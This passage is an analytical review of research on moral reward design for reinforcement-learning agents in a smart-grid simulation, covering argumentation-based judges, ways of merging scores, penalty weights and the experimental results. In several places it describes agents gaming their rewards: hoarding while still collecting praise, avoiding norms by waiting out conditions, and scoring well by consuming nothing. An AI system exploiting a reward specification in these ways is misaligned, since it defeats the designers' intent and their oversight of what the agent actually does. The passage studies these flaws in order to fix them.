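Whether this repair works depends on the scoring function. Suppose "has given energy" was the only argument that counted, and the new argument that cancels it is neutral. The simple score then falls from 1 to 1/2, and the grad score falls from above 0.5 to 0.5. The offset score stays at 1, because an action with no arguments already gets the maximum, so the agent can go on hoarding. The simple score also stays at 1 if another argument for the action remains and there are none against it. To make the repair work under both offset and simple, the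 designer can make the new argument count against the action as well as cancel "has given energy".

The repair can also punish good behaviour. A household that stores surplus solar energy at noon and shares it during an evening shortage does what its neighbours need. If the simulation's steps were long enough that evening came one step after noon, the new argument would cancel the praise for this too. The designer could add a third argument, "the micro-grid had a surplus when the agent stored", to attack the new argument's accusation of hoarding and restore the praise for giving. This has the same structure as the example about the short supply.

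Each such defence gives the agent a new condition to aim for. If a period of short supply excuses heavy consumption, an agent could go without energy for a few steps so it can consume freely afterwards, which would be a form of norm avoidance.

Judging behavior over time is also difficult. AJAR's world state contains only the latest actions and their consequences, which Chaput calls a very limited history. To judge hoarding, designers would need to keep a log of earlier actions, and an argument that checks only one step back would miss an agent that waited two steps before giving. The learner also needs some record of the past in its own observations. Otherwise, the same gift in what appears to be the same state would sometimes earn a high reward and sometimes a low one. The learner's battery charge provides only part of this record.

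Attacks are also all or nothing, so they have the same threshold problem as LAJIMA's labels. Chaput suggests using weighted argumentation graphs, in which an attack can weaken an argument without removing it. The reward could then fall gradually as the agent hoards more.

Chaput's hoarding agent is a fictional example, and the thesis reports no experiment in which designers found and repaired such behaviour. Chaput expects that people without programming experience might find graphs easier to read or edit than LAJIMA's rules, but did not test this.

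### Separate graphs or a shared one

In AJAR, an argument about sustainability cannot attack an argument about affordability, because the two belong to different graphs. Most earlier systems that combine argumentation with moral values allow such attacks, because they use value-based argumentation frameworks, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2002. In these frameworks, all the arguments share one graph, each is attached to a value, and the designer ranks the values. An attack fails if its target's value ranks higher than the attacking argument's value.

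Suppose a household buys energy from the national grid on a freezing night. The argument "the purchase kept the building warm" belongs to the value of security of supply, and the argument "the purchase relied on the national grid" belongs to sustainability. In a shared graph, the designer might let the two arguments attack each other. The argument whose value ranks higher then wins, so the purchase is acceptable if security of supply ranks above sustainability.

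AJAR does not resolve this conflict at the judging stage. If these are the only arguments and the simple function is used, the security-of-supply judge gives 1 and the sustainability judge gives 0. A formula then merges the two scores, and an average of 1/2 hides the disagreement, as it does in LAJIMA. Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, lists this loss of information among AJAR's limitations, because it hides dilemmas from the agent.

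Separate graphs are easier to maintain. Suppose a designer has four values with ten arguments each and wants to add a fifth value with ten more. In a shared graph, each new argument could attack or be attacked by any of the 40 existing ones, so the designer has up to 800 attacks to consider. AJAR has no attacks between values to consider because each value has its own graph. Removing a value is equally simple, and nobody has to agree on a ranking before training starts.

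But moral reasons tied to one value often bear on reasons tied to another. Alcaraz, who helped to create AJAR, later criticised it for assuming that one judge can assess each value in isolation, and called its way of merging the scores largely arbitrary. Designers can partly work around this separation because every judge has access to the whole state. For example, they could add a neutral argument, "the building was freezing", to the sustainability graph and let it attack the complaint about the purchase. This works for a few important exceptions, but with many, designers would be copying one value's concerns into another's graph and would have to update every copy when those concerns changed.

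Chaput argues that value-based frameworks suit agents that must make a decision, while separate graphs suit judges that only assess one. This argument has some merit, because a judge can report that an action was good in one respect and bad in another without choosing between them. But the learner receives a single reward, so the conflict still has to be resolved. AJAR uses a formula to do this, and a reader cannot inspect the reasons for the result as they can with the graphs.

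Another option is to combine the arguments without ranking the values in advance. Alcaraz describes Jiminy, a moral advisor that brings arguments from several stakeholders, such as a family, a manufacturer and the legal system, into one debate. Jiminy applies rules about whose view takes precedence only if neither the debate nor the stakeholders' combined norms resolve a dilemma. Alcaraz points out that if each stakeholder judged separately and a vote or a ranking settled the result, a stakeholder with a highly relevant argument could not change the others' verdicts. The same objection applies to AJAR's separate judges.

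### How much a judge has to know

A LAJIMA judge receives only the observations and action of the agent it is judging, but an AJAR judge receives data on the whole neighbourhood. It needs these data to establish that an agent consumed 27% more than the average, or to compare the agent with the median. The data also include each household's comfort, battery charge and finances, which the smart grid otherwise keeps private. Hourly energy data can also reveal when people are at home.

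Chaput replies that the judges act as a central controller outside the learning agents, so no household can read its neighbours' data. This protects residents from each other but not from whoever runs the controller. Some people may refuse to share their data, and Chaput accepts that this could limit how well the system judges and therefore what the agents learn. The thesis leaves open how to balance accuracy against privacy.

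The framework could instead restrict each judge to the learner's own observations, but this would rule out some arguments, such as "consumed more than the average". Arguments about how equally comfort is distributed would still work, because every agent already observes a shared measure of this. As a compromise, a separate program could compute the average and send the judge only that figure and the data of the agent being judged. The judge could then make the comparison without seeing the other households' records, though residents would still have to trust the separate program.

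## Turning verdicts and task reward into one number

Q-learning needs a single reward, but a smart grid agent with four judges receives four scores after every step, and many agents also earn reward for a task. The designer has to merge all of these, and the method determines which faults the agent corrects first and whether a large enough profit makes breaking a moral rule worthwhile.

### Average, minimum and weighted draw

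LAJIMA averages its judges' scores. For AJAR, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* compares the average with two other methods. If three judges score an action 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.6.

- The average gives a reward of (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6.
- The minimum gives 0.1.
- The weighted draw, which Chaput calls Weighted Random, picks one judge by chance and uses that judge's score. The chance of picking a judge is proportional to 1 minus its score. Here these shortfalls are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so the chances are 75%, 17% and 8%. Over many repetitions, the mean reward is 0.28.

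Raising the 0.8 to 0.9 increases the average as much as raising the 0.1 to 0.2, so an agent can neglect one value as long as it does well on the others.

Using the minimum prevents this. It follows a principle, which Chaput traces to Aristotle, of choosing the action whose worst consequence is the least immoral. The agent can raise its reward only by improving its lowest score, and once that score rises above another, the new lowest score becomes the reward.

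But a badly written judge can block all further learning. Suppose a faulty argumentation graph never scores an action above 0.2. As long as the other judges give higher scores, the reward cannot rise above 0.2, however much the agent improves on their values. Chaput noticed that the minimum could get stuck like this and proposed the weighted draw as a possible solution, because it sometimes returns one of the other judges' scores.

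The draw has a flaw of its own. The table shows the reward when one of three judges is stuck at 0.2 and the other two agree with each other:

| Score from each of the other two judges | Average | Minimum | Weighted draw (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Q-learning averages out random rewards, so the agent learns from the values in the last column. It would prefer an action that scores 0.7 with the two working judges to one that scores 1, because the draw is less likely to pick a judge that gives a higher score and never picks one that gives 1. Raising a score increases the mean reward only while the score is below the midpoint between the current mean reward and 1. The lowest score is always below that midpoint, so raising it would still increase the mean reward, but here the agent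 cannot raise it.

As written, the formula also fails when every judge gives 1, because all the shortfalls are then zero. It can produce negative probabilities if a score exceeds 1, which AJAR's ratio function allows.

A fixed formula could give the lowest score the most weight without these problems. For example, it could give 70% of the weight to the lowest score, 20% to the middle one and 10% to the highest. If one judge's score stayed at 0.2, raising the other two from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the reward from 0.29 to 0.41. Chaput points to related methods from the study of decisions with several criteria, such as leximin, which compares options by their lowest scores and breaks ties with the next lowest. However, researchers developed these methods for choosing between options, and Chaput thinks using them to produce a reward needs more experiments.

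### What a violation has to cost

The reward often has to combine moral scores with other aims. A smart grid may also need to balance production and consumption, and Chaput suggests merging such technical aims with the moral values. But a task reward rarely falls between 0 and 1. If a profit of 12 is averaged with moral scores between 0 and 1, the average will depend almost entirely on the profit. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give the moral scores.

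Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies. The careless policy has a task value of 10 but commits two violations, and the compliant policy has a task value of 6 and commits none. If each violation costs w, the totals are:

Careless: 10 − 2w

Compliant: 6

The careless policy gains 4 points from two violations, so the penalty w for each violation must be greater than 2. At w = 1.5, the careless policy still scores higher, 7 to 6. At w = 2, the policies tie, and the agent may learn either one. At w = 2.5, the compliant policy scores higher, 6 to 5.

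If we add a policy with a task value of 9 and one violation, its total at w = 2.5 is 6.5, so the agent would choose it over the compliant policy. It gains 3 points from a single violation, so w must now exceed 3. The penalty needed depends on the largest gain in task reward per violation, and the policy with that gain may not be the one with the most violations.

The required penalty can rise much further when violations are rare. A policy with a task value of 7 that commits a violation in one run out of 100 gains 1 point over a policy with no violations, at a rate of only 0.01 expected violations per run. The penalty must therefore exceed 100 per violation to make the policy unattractive.

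Neufeld proves that the same policies comply best with the norms whether each violation counts as −1 or −100. In a weighted sum, however, the result depends on the penalty multiplied by its weight. A penalty of −10 with a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a penalty of −1 with a weight of 2, so a designer who fixes the penalty still has to find the weight.

### Computing a sufficient weight

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) calculate the weight instead of finding it by trial and error. They aim to design an environment whose rewards make ethical behaviour the best choice, so that even a simple Q-learning agent will learn it.

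They begin by writing the ethical objective as a reward. In their definition, a moral value consists of a set of norms and a function that grades actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The ethical reward has two components:

- The penalty component, R_N, is −1 for each norm that the action violates.
- The praise component, R_E, is the action's grade if the grade is positive, and 0 otherwise.

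Praise is included because norms alone would not encourage good actions that go beyond duty, such as acts of charity. An action that is blameworthy but permitted gets 0, to avoid restricting the agent further.

A policy is ethical if it never violates a norm and earns as much praise as any policy can. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest task value of all ethical policies. With R₀ as the task reward, the agent learns from the weighted sum:

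R = R₀ + w · (R_N + R_E)

The smallest suitable w comes from three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull, which contains every policy that is optimal for at least one positive weight, along with its task value and ethical value.
2. Take the policy with the highest ethical value and the one with the second highest.
3. Find the weight at which their totals are equal. Any larger weight will do.

As the weight rises, the ethical policy overtakes the policy with the second-highest ethical value last, so the other policies on the hull can be ignored.

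Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that this works for every finite Markov decision process that has at least one ethical policy. Every optimal policy in the new environment is then ethical-optimal. They also assume a single moral value whose norms do not contradict each other, and the result only helps if the agent finds an optimal policy.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that an ethical policy exists, meaning one with no penalties and the most praise possible. This assumption partly answers Chaput's objection that an agent could make up for a theft by giving the stolen goods away, because a policy that steals and gives must have a lower total than an ethical policy. But if the agent can give away only what it has stolen, stealing and giving total −1 + 1 = 0, the same as doing neither. The policy with the most praise then breaks a norm, so no policy is ethical and the theorem does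 not apply.

The same assumption excludes dilemmas. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify the exclusion with an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a machine that chooses wrongly in a true dilemma does no more harm than a human would, because there are good arguments for every option.

### The public civility game

Their test environment is a small game in which two agents travel to their destinations and rubbish blocks the path of one of them, the learner. The learner can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which takes time. The other agent follows a fixed routine, with a 50% chance of standing still at the start. The learner receives 20 for reaching its destination and −1 at every other step. It also receives an ethical reward of −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin.

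Three policies lie on the convex hull:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Weights for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish aside regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −0.5 | Up to 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 7 and above |

The values are small because the discount factor is only 0.7. A reward of 1 after four steps is therefore worth 0.7⁴ = 0.24, which matches the ethical policy's score.

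The ethical policy beats the regimented one when

0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

which gives w > 7. A designer who compared the ethical policy only with the unethical one would have stopped at about 5.5. The agent would then have learned the regimented policy, which keeps the norm but earns half the praise.

With a weight of 7.1, the Q-learning agent settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. (The account of the training run gives the weight as 0.71, which is probably a misprint because the unethical policy would be optimal at that weight.) The result confirms the calculation, but the game is so small that the theorem already guaranteed the outcome.

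Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight so that the new environment stays close to the original, but this leaves little room for error. At a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy has a total of 2.294 and the regimented policy 2.282. The difference is 0.012, so a slight error in the Q-values could reverse their order. At a weight of 20, the difference would be 1.56.

A learner with a small table of Q-values can usually detect such a narrow gap if it trains for long enough, but a neural network may not. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) makes the guarantee conditional on the agent learning a policy close enough to the optimal one. Rodríguez Soto's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), which includes the civility work, limits the guarantee to agents that use tables. No deep reinforcement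 learning algorithm, the kind that uses neural networks, has been proven to find an optimal policy.

Rodríguez Soto also argues that designing the environment helps with agents built by other people, whose learning methods the designer cannot control. Those agents would still have to learn from the designer's rewards.

A weighted sum can also fail to prevent some violations. Neufeld tested one in a miniature Pac-Man game with a single ghost, where eating the ghost earns 200 points but violates a norm. After 9,000 training games, the agent ate an average of 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for an agent that ignored the norm. An agent that put compliance strictly ahead of points had identical results, so a larger weight would probably not have prevented the remaining violations.

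### When no penalty is large enough

If the penalty is fixed, a household will still commit a violation once the national grid's offer is high enough. Doubling the penalty only doubles the profit needed to make the violation worthwhile. If task reward has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is enough to prevent violations.

In a finite problem, task reward has a limit because one of the finitely many pairs of state and action must have the largest expected reward. If every reward lies between −10 and 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted total must lie between −100 and 100, since 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. Breaking a norm can therefore never gain more than 200.

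There must also be a limit to how rare a violation can be. An agent with three states and two actions in each has 2³ = 8 policies that always take the same action in a given state. Each policy that falls short of the ethical one has its own break-even weight, and the designer only needs to choose a weight above the highest of these. The proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues includes this step, which requires a highest break-even weight to exist.

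With infinitely many policies, there may be no fixed weight that is large enough, even if task reward is limited. For example, suppose a series of policies each gain 1 point over the compliant policy, with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on expected violations. Their break-even weights are 2, 3, 4 and so on, so any fixed weight is too small for some of them. A problem with continuous actions, such as the smart grid's energy quantities, can have infinitely many policies.

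Even in a finite problem, the weight may be too large to be practical. If a policy gains 200 points of task reward but adds 0.01 expected violations, the penalty for each violation must exceed 20,000 points to outweigh the gain. At a learning rate of 0.1, one violation would then shift a Q-value by about 2,000, while the differences in task reward that the agent needs to learn may be only a point or two. The agent would need a great deal of experience to average out such large changes.

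The limit also covers only the rewards that the designer included in the calculation. If the national grid doubles its prices and the agent keeps learning, the old weight may be too small, and the designer would have to calculate a new one. Lexicographic selection needs no such weight, because it compares actions first by their violations and then by their task reward.

### Taking the moral reward from human behaviour

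The methods described so far require someone to write the norms. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to avoid this by deriving the extra reward from data on how people behave while pursuing many different goals, such as walking, jogging or shopping. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so a strong pattern across all these activities is likely to reflect a shared ethical code.

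From these data, a program estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state. It then compares these probabilities with the learner's own and adjusts the task reward:

- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, taking it costs the agent c_n · D.
- If people very often take an action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, taking it earns the agent c_p · D.
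- In all other cases, the reward does not change.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the human ones and is 0 when they are identical. The designer chooses the weights c_n and c_p.

In the first experiment, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by moving onto its square, but hurts a quiet baby by doing the same. The task reward does not include either effect.

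With ethics shaping, the robot learned to hurt fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones. It comforted more crying babies than the simulated people did, because the learning method carries rewards back to earlier moves, which lets the robot plan its route. The extra goals did not noticeably slow its learning.

The test was easy, however, because the robot had little reason to choose between speed and ethics. There are 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, and Wu and Lin expected some of them to avoid the quiet babies and pass many of the crying ones. The human data were also artificial, generated by Wu and Lin from random walks that followed the two rules about babies 95% of the time. The experiment shows that an agent can recover rules from behaviour that follows them, but not that real human behaviour contains the right rules.

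Ethics shaping still requires choosing a weight. Wu and Lin tried different values of c_n and c_p and reported the best results. The penalty also shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose a quiet baby is in the way, the only alternative to stepping on its square is to go round, and people step on the square 5% of the time. D is then 2.38 for an agent that steps on it 90% of the time and 0.14 for one that does so 20% of the time. If c_n = 1 and going round loses 2 points, the penalty outweighs that loss for the first agent but not for the second, which still hurts babies four times as often as people do.

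### Treating moral values as exchangeable

In any weighted sum, a large enough gain in one term makes up for a loss in another. When the terms are task reward and violations, a large weight on violations can prevent this, at least in a finite problem. Between moral values, no weight can prevent it without making one value dominate. For example, if inclusiveness counts a hundred times as much as sustainability, sustainability hardly affects the agent's behaviour.

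The designer can also set the exchange rate by accident when scaling the scores. Multiplying one judge's scores by ten has the same effect as making the value it represents ten times as important. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers the related problem of an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right, when the theories' rewards may be fundamentally incomparable. It proposes that each theory should influence the outcome in proportion to its credibility, regardless of the scale of its rewards. Someone still has to decide how credible each theory is.

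A defender of weighted sums can reply that an agent has to act, so any method must settle such conflicts somehow, and explicit weights at least let people see and criticise the exchange rate. This is a fair defence of using numbers, but a fixed rate also assumes that the same trade is acceptable in every situation. People may accept a small loss of sustainability for warmth on a freezing night but refuse the same trade in spring. A judge can partly account for this by changing its scores with the situation, but the merging formula still applies the same rate everywhere.

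Some compromises also can't be reached with any fixed set of weights. The careless policy from earlier has a task value of 10 and two violations, and the compliant one has 6 and none. A compromise between them might have a task value of 7.5 and one violation. When the penalty per violation is below 2, the careless policy beats the compromise, and when it is above 2, the compliant policy does. At exactly 2, both beat it by 6 to 5.5. A designer who preferred the compromise could not get it by adjusting the weight. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) explains that trying different weights finds only policies on the convex hull. This doesn't affect the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, because the ethical-optimal policy is always on the hull.

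A weighted sum also ignores how harm is distributed across runs. An agent that commits one violation in each of ten runs has the same average as one that commits ten violations in a single run and none in the other nine. A designer who considers the second pattern much worse needs a formula other than a simple weighted sum.

These objections all concern merging the scores before the agent learns from them. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping the rewards as a list, one per objective, so that ethical trade-offs stay explicit. Chaput likewise proposes sending every judge's score to the agent, because AJAR's merged reward hides dilemmas from it. The agent could then detect conflicts and settle them according to the preferences of the building's occupants.

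## What the smart grid experiments found

Before testing LAJIMA and AJAR in the smart grid, Chaput tested the learning agents with ordinary mathematical rewards. The scores from those earlier tests measure facts about the neighbourhood, such as how equal its buildings are, while the later scores measure only how highly the judges rated the agents.

### Fitting continuous amounts into a table

A Q-table needs a row for each state and a column for each action. A smart grid agent observes eleven continuous numbers and sets six continuous amounts, so it would almost never observe the same state twice, and most cells would get at most one update. Chaput's thesis chapter *Learning behaviours* solves this with two algorithms, Q-SOM and Q-DSOM, which extend a method Smith published in 2002.

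Q-SOM relies on self-organizing maps, a type of neural network that represents many data points by a few typical ones. Each neuron in the map stores a list of numbers, called its prototype. When a new data point arrives, the map finds the neuron with the closest prototype and moves that prototype towards the point. It also moves the prototypes of neighbouring neurons a little. Over time, the prototypes spread across the regions where data occur.

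Every agent has two maps. The state map has 12 × 12 = 144 neurons, one for each row of the Q-table, and the action map has 3 × 3 = 9 neurons, one for each column. The table therefore has only 1,296 cells. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the state neuron whose prototype is closest to its observations, which gives the row.
2. It draws one of the nine columns at random, with better odds for higher Q-values.
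3. It takes the six amounts in that action neuron's prototype and adds random noise to each.
4. It carries out the resulting action and receives a reward.
5. It adds the reward to the discounted value of the new state. If the total exceeds the Q-value in the chosen cell, the noise seems to have improved the action, so the agent moves the action prototype towards it.
6. It updates the Q-table, including the cells for similar states and actions, and moves the state prototypes towards its observations.

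Step 5 lets nine columns search a very wide range of actions. Suppose a prototype consumes 0.40 of the building's maximum, the noise raises this to 0.50, and the result is better than expected. With Chaput's learning rate of 0.2, the prototype moves to 0.42.

Q-DSOM replaces both maps with dynamic self-organizing maps, in which the size of a move depends more strongly on distance. With Chaput's learning rate of 0.7 for actions, a prototype that differs from the new action by 0.1 in one amount moves by 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007, while one that differs by 0.5 moves by 0.175. The map therefore changes very little in response to small deviations but quickly when the data shift.

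Chaput keeps the exploration and learning rates constant in both algorithms so that the agents can adapt whenever moral expectations change. Designers usually reduce these rates during training so that behaviour settles. With constant rates, the agents never stop trying random variations, which can lower their scores.

Two of the printed formulas need correcting before reuse. The temperature setting should control how strongly step 2 favours high Q-values, but it cancels out because it divides the exponentials instead of the Q-values inside them. The Q-table update formula wrongly shrinks the values of dissimilar states and actions at every step. The step-by-step listing that Chaput and colleagues published in 2023 avoids this second error.

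### Isolating one agent's contribution

When many agents share a grid, it is hard to tell which of them deserves credit for a good result. Chaput and colleagues compare three ways to assign it. If every agent receives the same global reward, a careless agent is rewarded for its neighbours' work. If each agent receives a local reward for its own results only, it has no reason to help others. For example, two such agents that meet at a narrow bridge may both refuse to give way.

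The third option is the difference reward:

D = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except this agent's)

G is the score of the whole group, and the second term is the score the group would have had if this agent had not acted. The agent gets a positive reward if it raised the group's score and a negative one if it lowered it.

For equity, Chaput defines G as 1 minus the Hoover index, which is the share of total comfort that would have to move from better-off to worse-off buildings to make them all equal. Suppose three buildings have a comfort of 0.6 and a fourth has 0.2. The total is 2.0, so an equal share is 0.5 and the fourth building lacks 0.3. The Hoover index is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, and equity is 0.85. Without the fourth building, equity would be 1, so that building's reward is 0.85 − 1 = −0.15. Each of the others gets about 0.04.

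However, Chaput's formula only removes the agent's comfort from the list and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so it does not calculate what would have happened if the agent had not acted. Suppose one of the comfortable buildings gives away spare energy, which raises the fourth building's comfort to 0.4. Equity in the neighbourhood rises from 0.85 to 0.93, but the giver's reward falls from about 0.04 to 0.015 because removing the giver now makes less difference to equity. The formula encourages each building to keep its comfort close to the others', but it does not directly reward generosity.

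### Ordinary rewards against neural networks

Chaput ran the learners with seven reward functions:

- Equity is the difference reward just described.
- Over-consumption gives less reward when agents take more energy than the micro-grid can supply.
- Comfort is the building's own comfort.
- Weighted sum is 0.8 times the over-consumption reward plus 0.2 times comfort.
- Product multiplies the over-consumption reward by comfort.
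- One change starts with over-consumption alone and switches at step 2,000 to the average of over-consumption and equity.
- Two changes does the same, then adds comfort to the average at step 6,000.

The small neighbourhood had 20 households, 5 offices and 1 school, and the medium one was roughly four times as large. The daily version repeated the same average day, while the annual version included the seasons.

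For comparison, Chaput ran two established algorithms that use neural networks. DDPG, from 2015, trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. MADDPG, its 2017 extension for several agents, gives the evaluating network every agent's data during training. Chaput tuned all four algorithms on the reward with two changes and ran each one ten times in every scenario, for a total of 1,120 runs.

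The table gives the average scores for the annual version, first for the small neighbourhood and then for the medium one. For most rewards, 1 is the best possible score. Chaput's tables omit comfort.

| Reward | Q-SOM | Q-DSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.53 |
| Over-consumption | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.37 / 0.33 |
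| Weighted sum | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
| Product | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| One change | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Two changes | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.62 |

Across both versions and both sizes, there are 24 comparisons between each pair of algorithms. Q-SOM did significantly better than MADDPG in all 24 and significantly better than DDPG in 20. In many of them the p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, is 0.00000541. This is the lowest value the test can produce with ten runs per algorithm, and it means every Q-SOM run beat every run of the other algorithm. The gap can still be tiny, as on equity in the medium annual neighbourhood, where the p-value is the lowest possible but Q-SOM and DDPG both average 1.00.

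*Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the last chapter of the thesis, claims that the new algorithms learn better than both baselines. This is true of Q-SOM but not of Q-DSOM, which did significantly better than DDPG in only six of 24 comparisons. All six involved a reward that changed during the run, which fits the purpose of the dynamic maps.

MADDPG had more information than the other algorithms during training but scored only about 0.54 on equity, where the others came close to 1. It may have needed more training, so these results are weak evidence about how useful shared data would be.

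Agents can also easily earn some of the rewards through undesirable behaviour. Chaput notes that they can avoid over-consumption by consuming nothing. A neighbourhood that consumed almost nothing would score close to 1 on over-consumption and about 0.8 on the weighted sum. In the medium annual neighbourhood, Q-DSOM and DDPG scored slightly less than that on the weighted sum, and Q-SOM scored 0.84. Equity has the same weakness, because a neighbourhood can score perfectly when all its buildings are equally cold.

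The product is a better test because agents that consumed nothing would score 0. Q-SOM averaged 0.81. If neither factor can exceed 1, each must have averaged at least 0.81, so the agents both kept over-consumption fairly low and kept comfort fairly high.

Agents can satisfy the reward with one change without adapting, because buildings that all consume equally little satisfy it both before and after step 2,000. The second change adds comfort, which conflicts with low consumption, so Q-SOM's lead over DDPG on the reward with both changes (0.89 to 0.77 in the small annual neighbourhood) is better evidence that Q-SOM adapts. But these scores are averages over the whole run, so they do not show how quickly the agents recovered after each change.

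### How many agents there were

The sources give different sizes for the medium neighbourhood. *Learning behaviours* lists 80 households, 19 offices and 1 school, which makes 100 agents. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* lists 20 offices instead of 19, for a total of 101, although it describes the sizes as exactly the same as before. The final chapter mentions satisfactory results with "a high number (50)" of agents, which matches neither total.

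The total was most likely 100 agents. The 2023 paper on Q-SOM and Q-DSOM and Chaput, Duval and colleagues' *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique*, a French version of the 2021 LAJIMA paper, both give 19 offices. One office more or less would hardly affect the results, but if the maximum were 50 agents, Chaput would have tested the method at half the scale.

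Each neighbourhood also has one school. In the small neighbourhood, the school accounts for 63% of what all the buildings together could draw from the micro-grid in one step, compared with about 30% in the medium one. Comparing the two sizes therefore mixes two effects, because the medium neighbourhood has more agents to adapt to, but its largest agent has less influence.

### Learning from LAJIMA's judges

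Chaput then replaced the mathematical rewards with LAJIMA's four judges and ran both learners in seven scenarios. One used all four judges throughout, four used a single judge each, and two added or removed judges during the run. Chaput repeated each scenario ten times and defined the score as the agents' average reward at the end of the simulation.

Affordability and security of supply, each on its own, scored nearly 1, while inclusiveness scored about 0.5. The two learners performed similarly except when environmental sustainability was the only value.

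Under the rules in the thesis's appendix, the security-of-supply judge gives a score of 1 only if a building consumes more than 100 Wh and has a comfort of at least 0.8. An average near 1 therefore means that the buildings were comfortable almost all the time, which is what the value is meant to achieve.

The affordability result is less reassuring. The affordability judge gives a 1 only if the agent sells more than 100 Wh to the national grid, so an average near 1 means the agents were selling at almost every step. The stated rule was only that occupants should not pay too much, and an agent that spent nothing and sold nothing would have followed it but scored 1/2.

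The sales may not have been real. The judge uses the amount an agent sets. In one example from the thesis, a household sets its storage to 2,000 Wh, although its battery holds 500 Wh. If the simulator limits such transfers afterwards, the judge could still reward an agent for selling energy it did not have.

A random agent would also do fairly well on affordability. A household that chose its sales at random between 0 and 2,500 Wh would sell more than 100 Wh on 96% of steps. On those steps it would score 1, or 1/2 if it also bought too much while over budget. Chaput reports no scores for random agents, so it is unclear how much of the affordability result comes from learning.

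The inclusiveness score says little about learning either, because under the printed rules an agent cannot change it with the action being judged.

Exploration noise makes sustainability harder to achieve, because the agents add it before the conversion to watt-hours. Even when the chosen prototype buys nothing from the national grid, the noise pushes the purchase above the 100 Wh limit on at least a quarter of steps for a household and about half for a school. The two learners use different amounts of noise, which may partly explain why they differed on sustainability.

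Chaput found no significant difference between the small and medium neighbourhoods (p = 0.74) and concluded that the approach scales. Chaput and colleagues had reported a similar result in the French paper, with 20 runs per scenario and p = 0.83. But these tests could have missed a difference, especially with scores this coarse. The security-of-supply score would stay at 1 even if comfort fell from 0.95 to 0.85 in the larger neighbourhood. The finer mathematical rewards did show an effect of size. Q-SOM's score fell from 0.89 to 0.83 on the annual reward with two changes.

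### Learning from AJAR's judges

With AJAR, Chaput varied the five scoring functions, the three ways of merging scores, the set of active judges, the neighbourhood's size and whether the data was yearly or daily. Every combination scored above 0.9. Chaput takes this as evidence that AJAR's rewards reflect small improvements well enough for agents to learn from them.

But the same score means different things under different functions. Under offset, an action that raises no arguments scores 1, so an average of 0.95 is lower than an agent would get by doing nothing of moral significance.

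Chaput also observes that offset, grad and simple seem to give slightly higher rewards than diff and ratio. At least the difference between grad and diff follows from their formulas, since behaviour that scores 0.90 under diff scores 0.95 under grad. Likewise, the minimum of several scores cannot exceed their average, so a lower result with the minimum would not mean the agents behaved worse.

The most informative scores come from combining the minimum with diff or grad. If the lowest of the four scores averages more than 0.9, each judge's own average must also be above 0.9. Under diff, this means that nearly all the favourable arguments in every graph hold at nearly every step, and hardly any of the unfavourable ones do. That would be impressive if the graphs are hard to satisfy, but their favourable arguments may be easy to satisfy. Chaput did not run AJAR's judges one at a time, so no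 separate results show which values the agents found difficult.

Q-DSOM scored higher than Q-SOM in most of the AJAR tests, and the difference was highly significant. With mathematical rewards, Q-SOM did better in almost every test. So neither learner is better in general, and the ranking might change again if Chaput tuned both for the new rewards.

Under LAJIMA's printed rules, no agent could consistently score above 0.9 with all four judges active, however well it learned. An agent that sells more than 100 Wh can get at most 1 for affordability, 1 for security of supply, 4/5 for sustainability and 3/4 for inclusiveness, which averages 0.89. If it sells less, affordability drops to 1/2, and the best average is 0.81. AJAR's scores therefore cannot show that agents learn better from arguments than from LAJIMA's rules.

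Chaput accepts that LAJIMA's results could have been better and suggests that its rules were too naive. This seems fair, but comparing the two methods would need a common measure, such as the buildings' actual comfort or their trade with the national grid.

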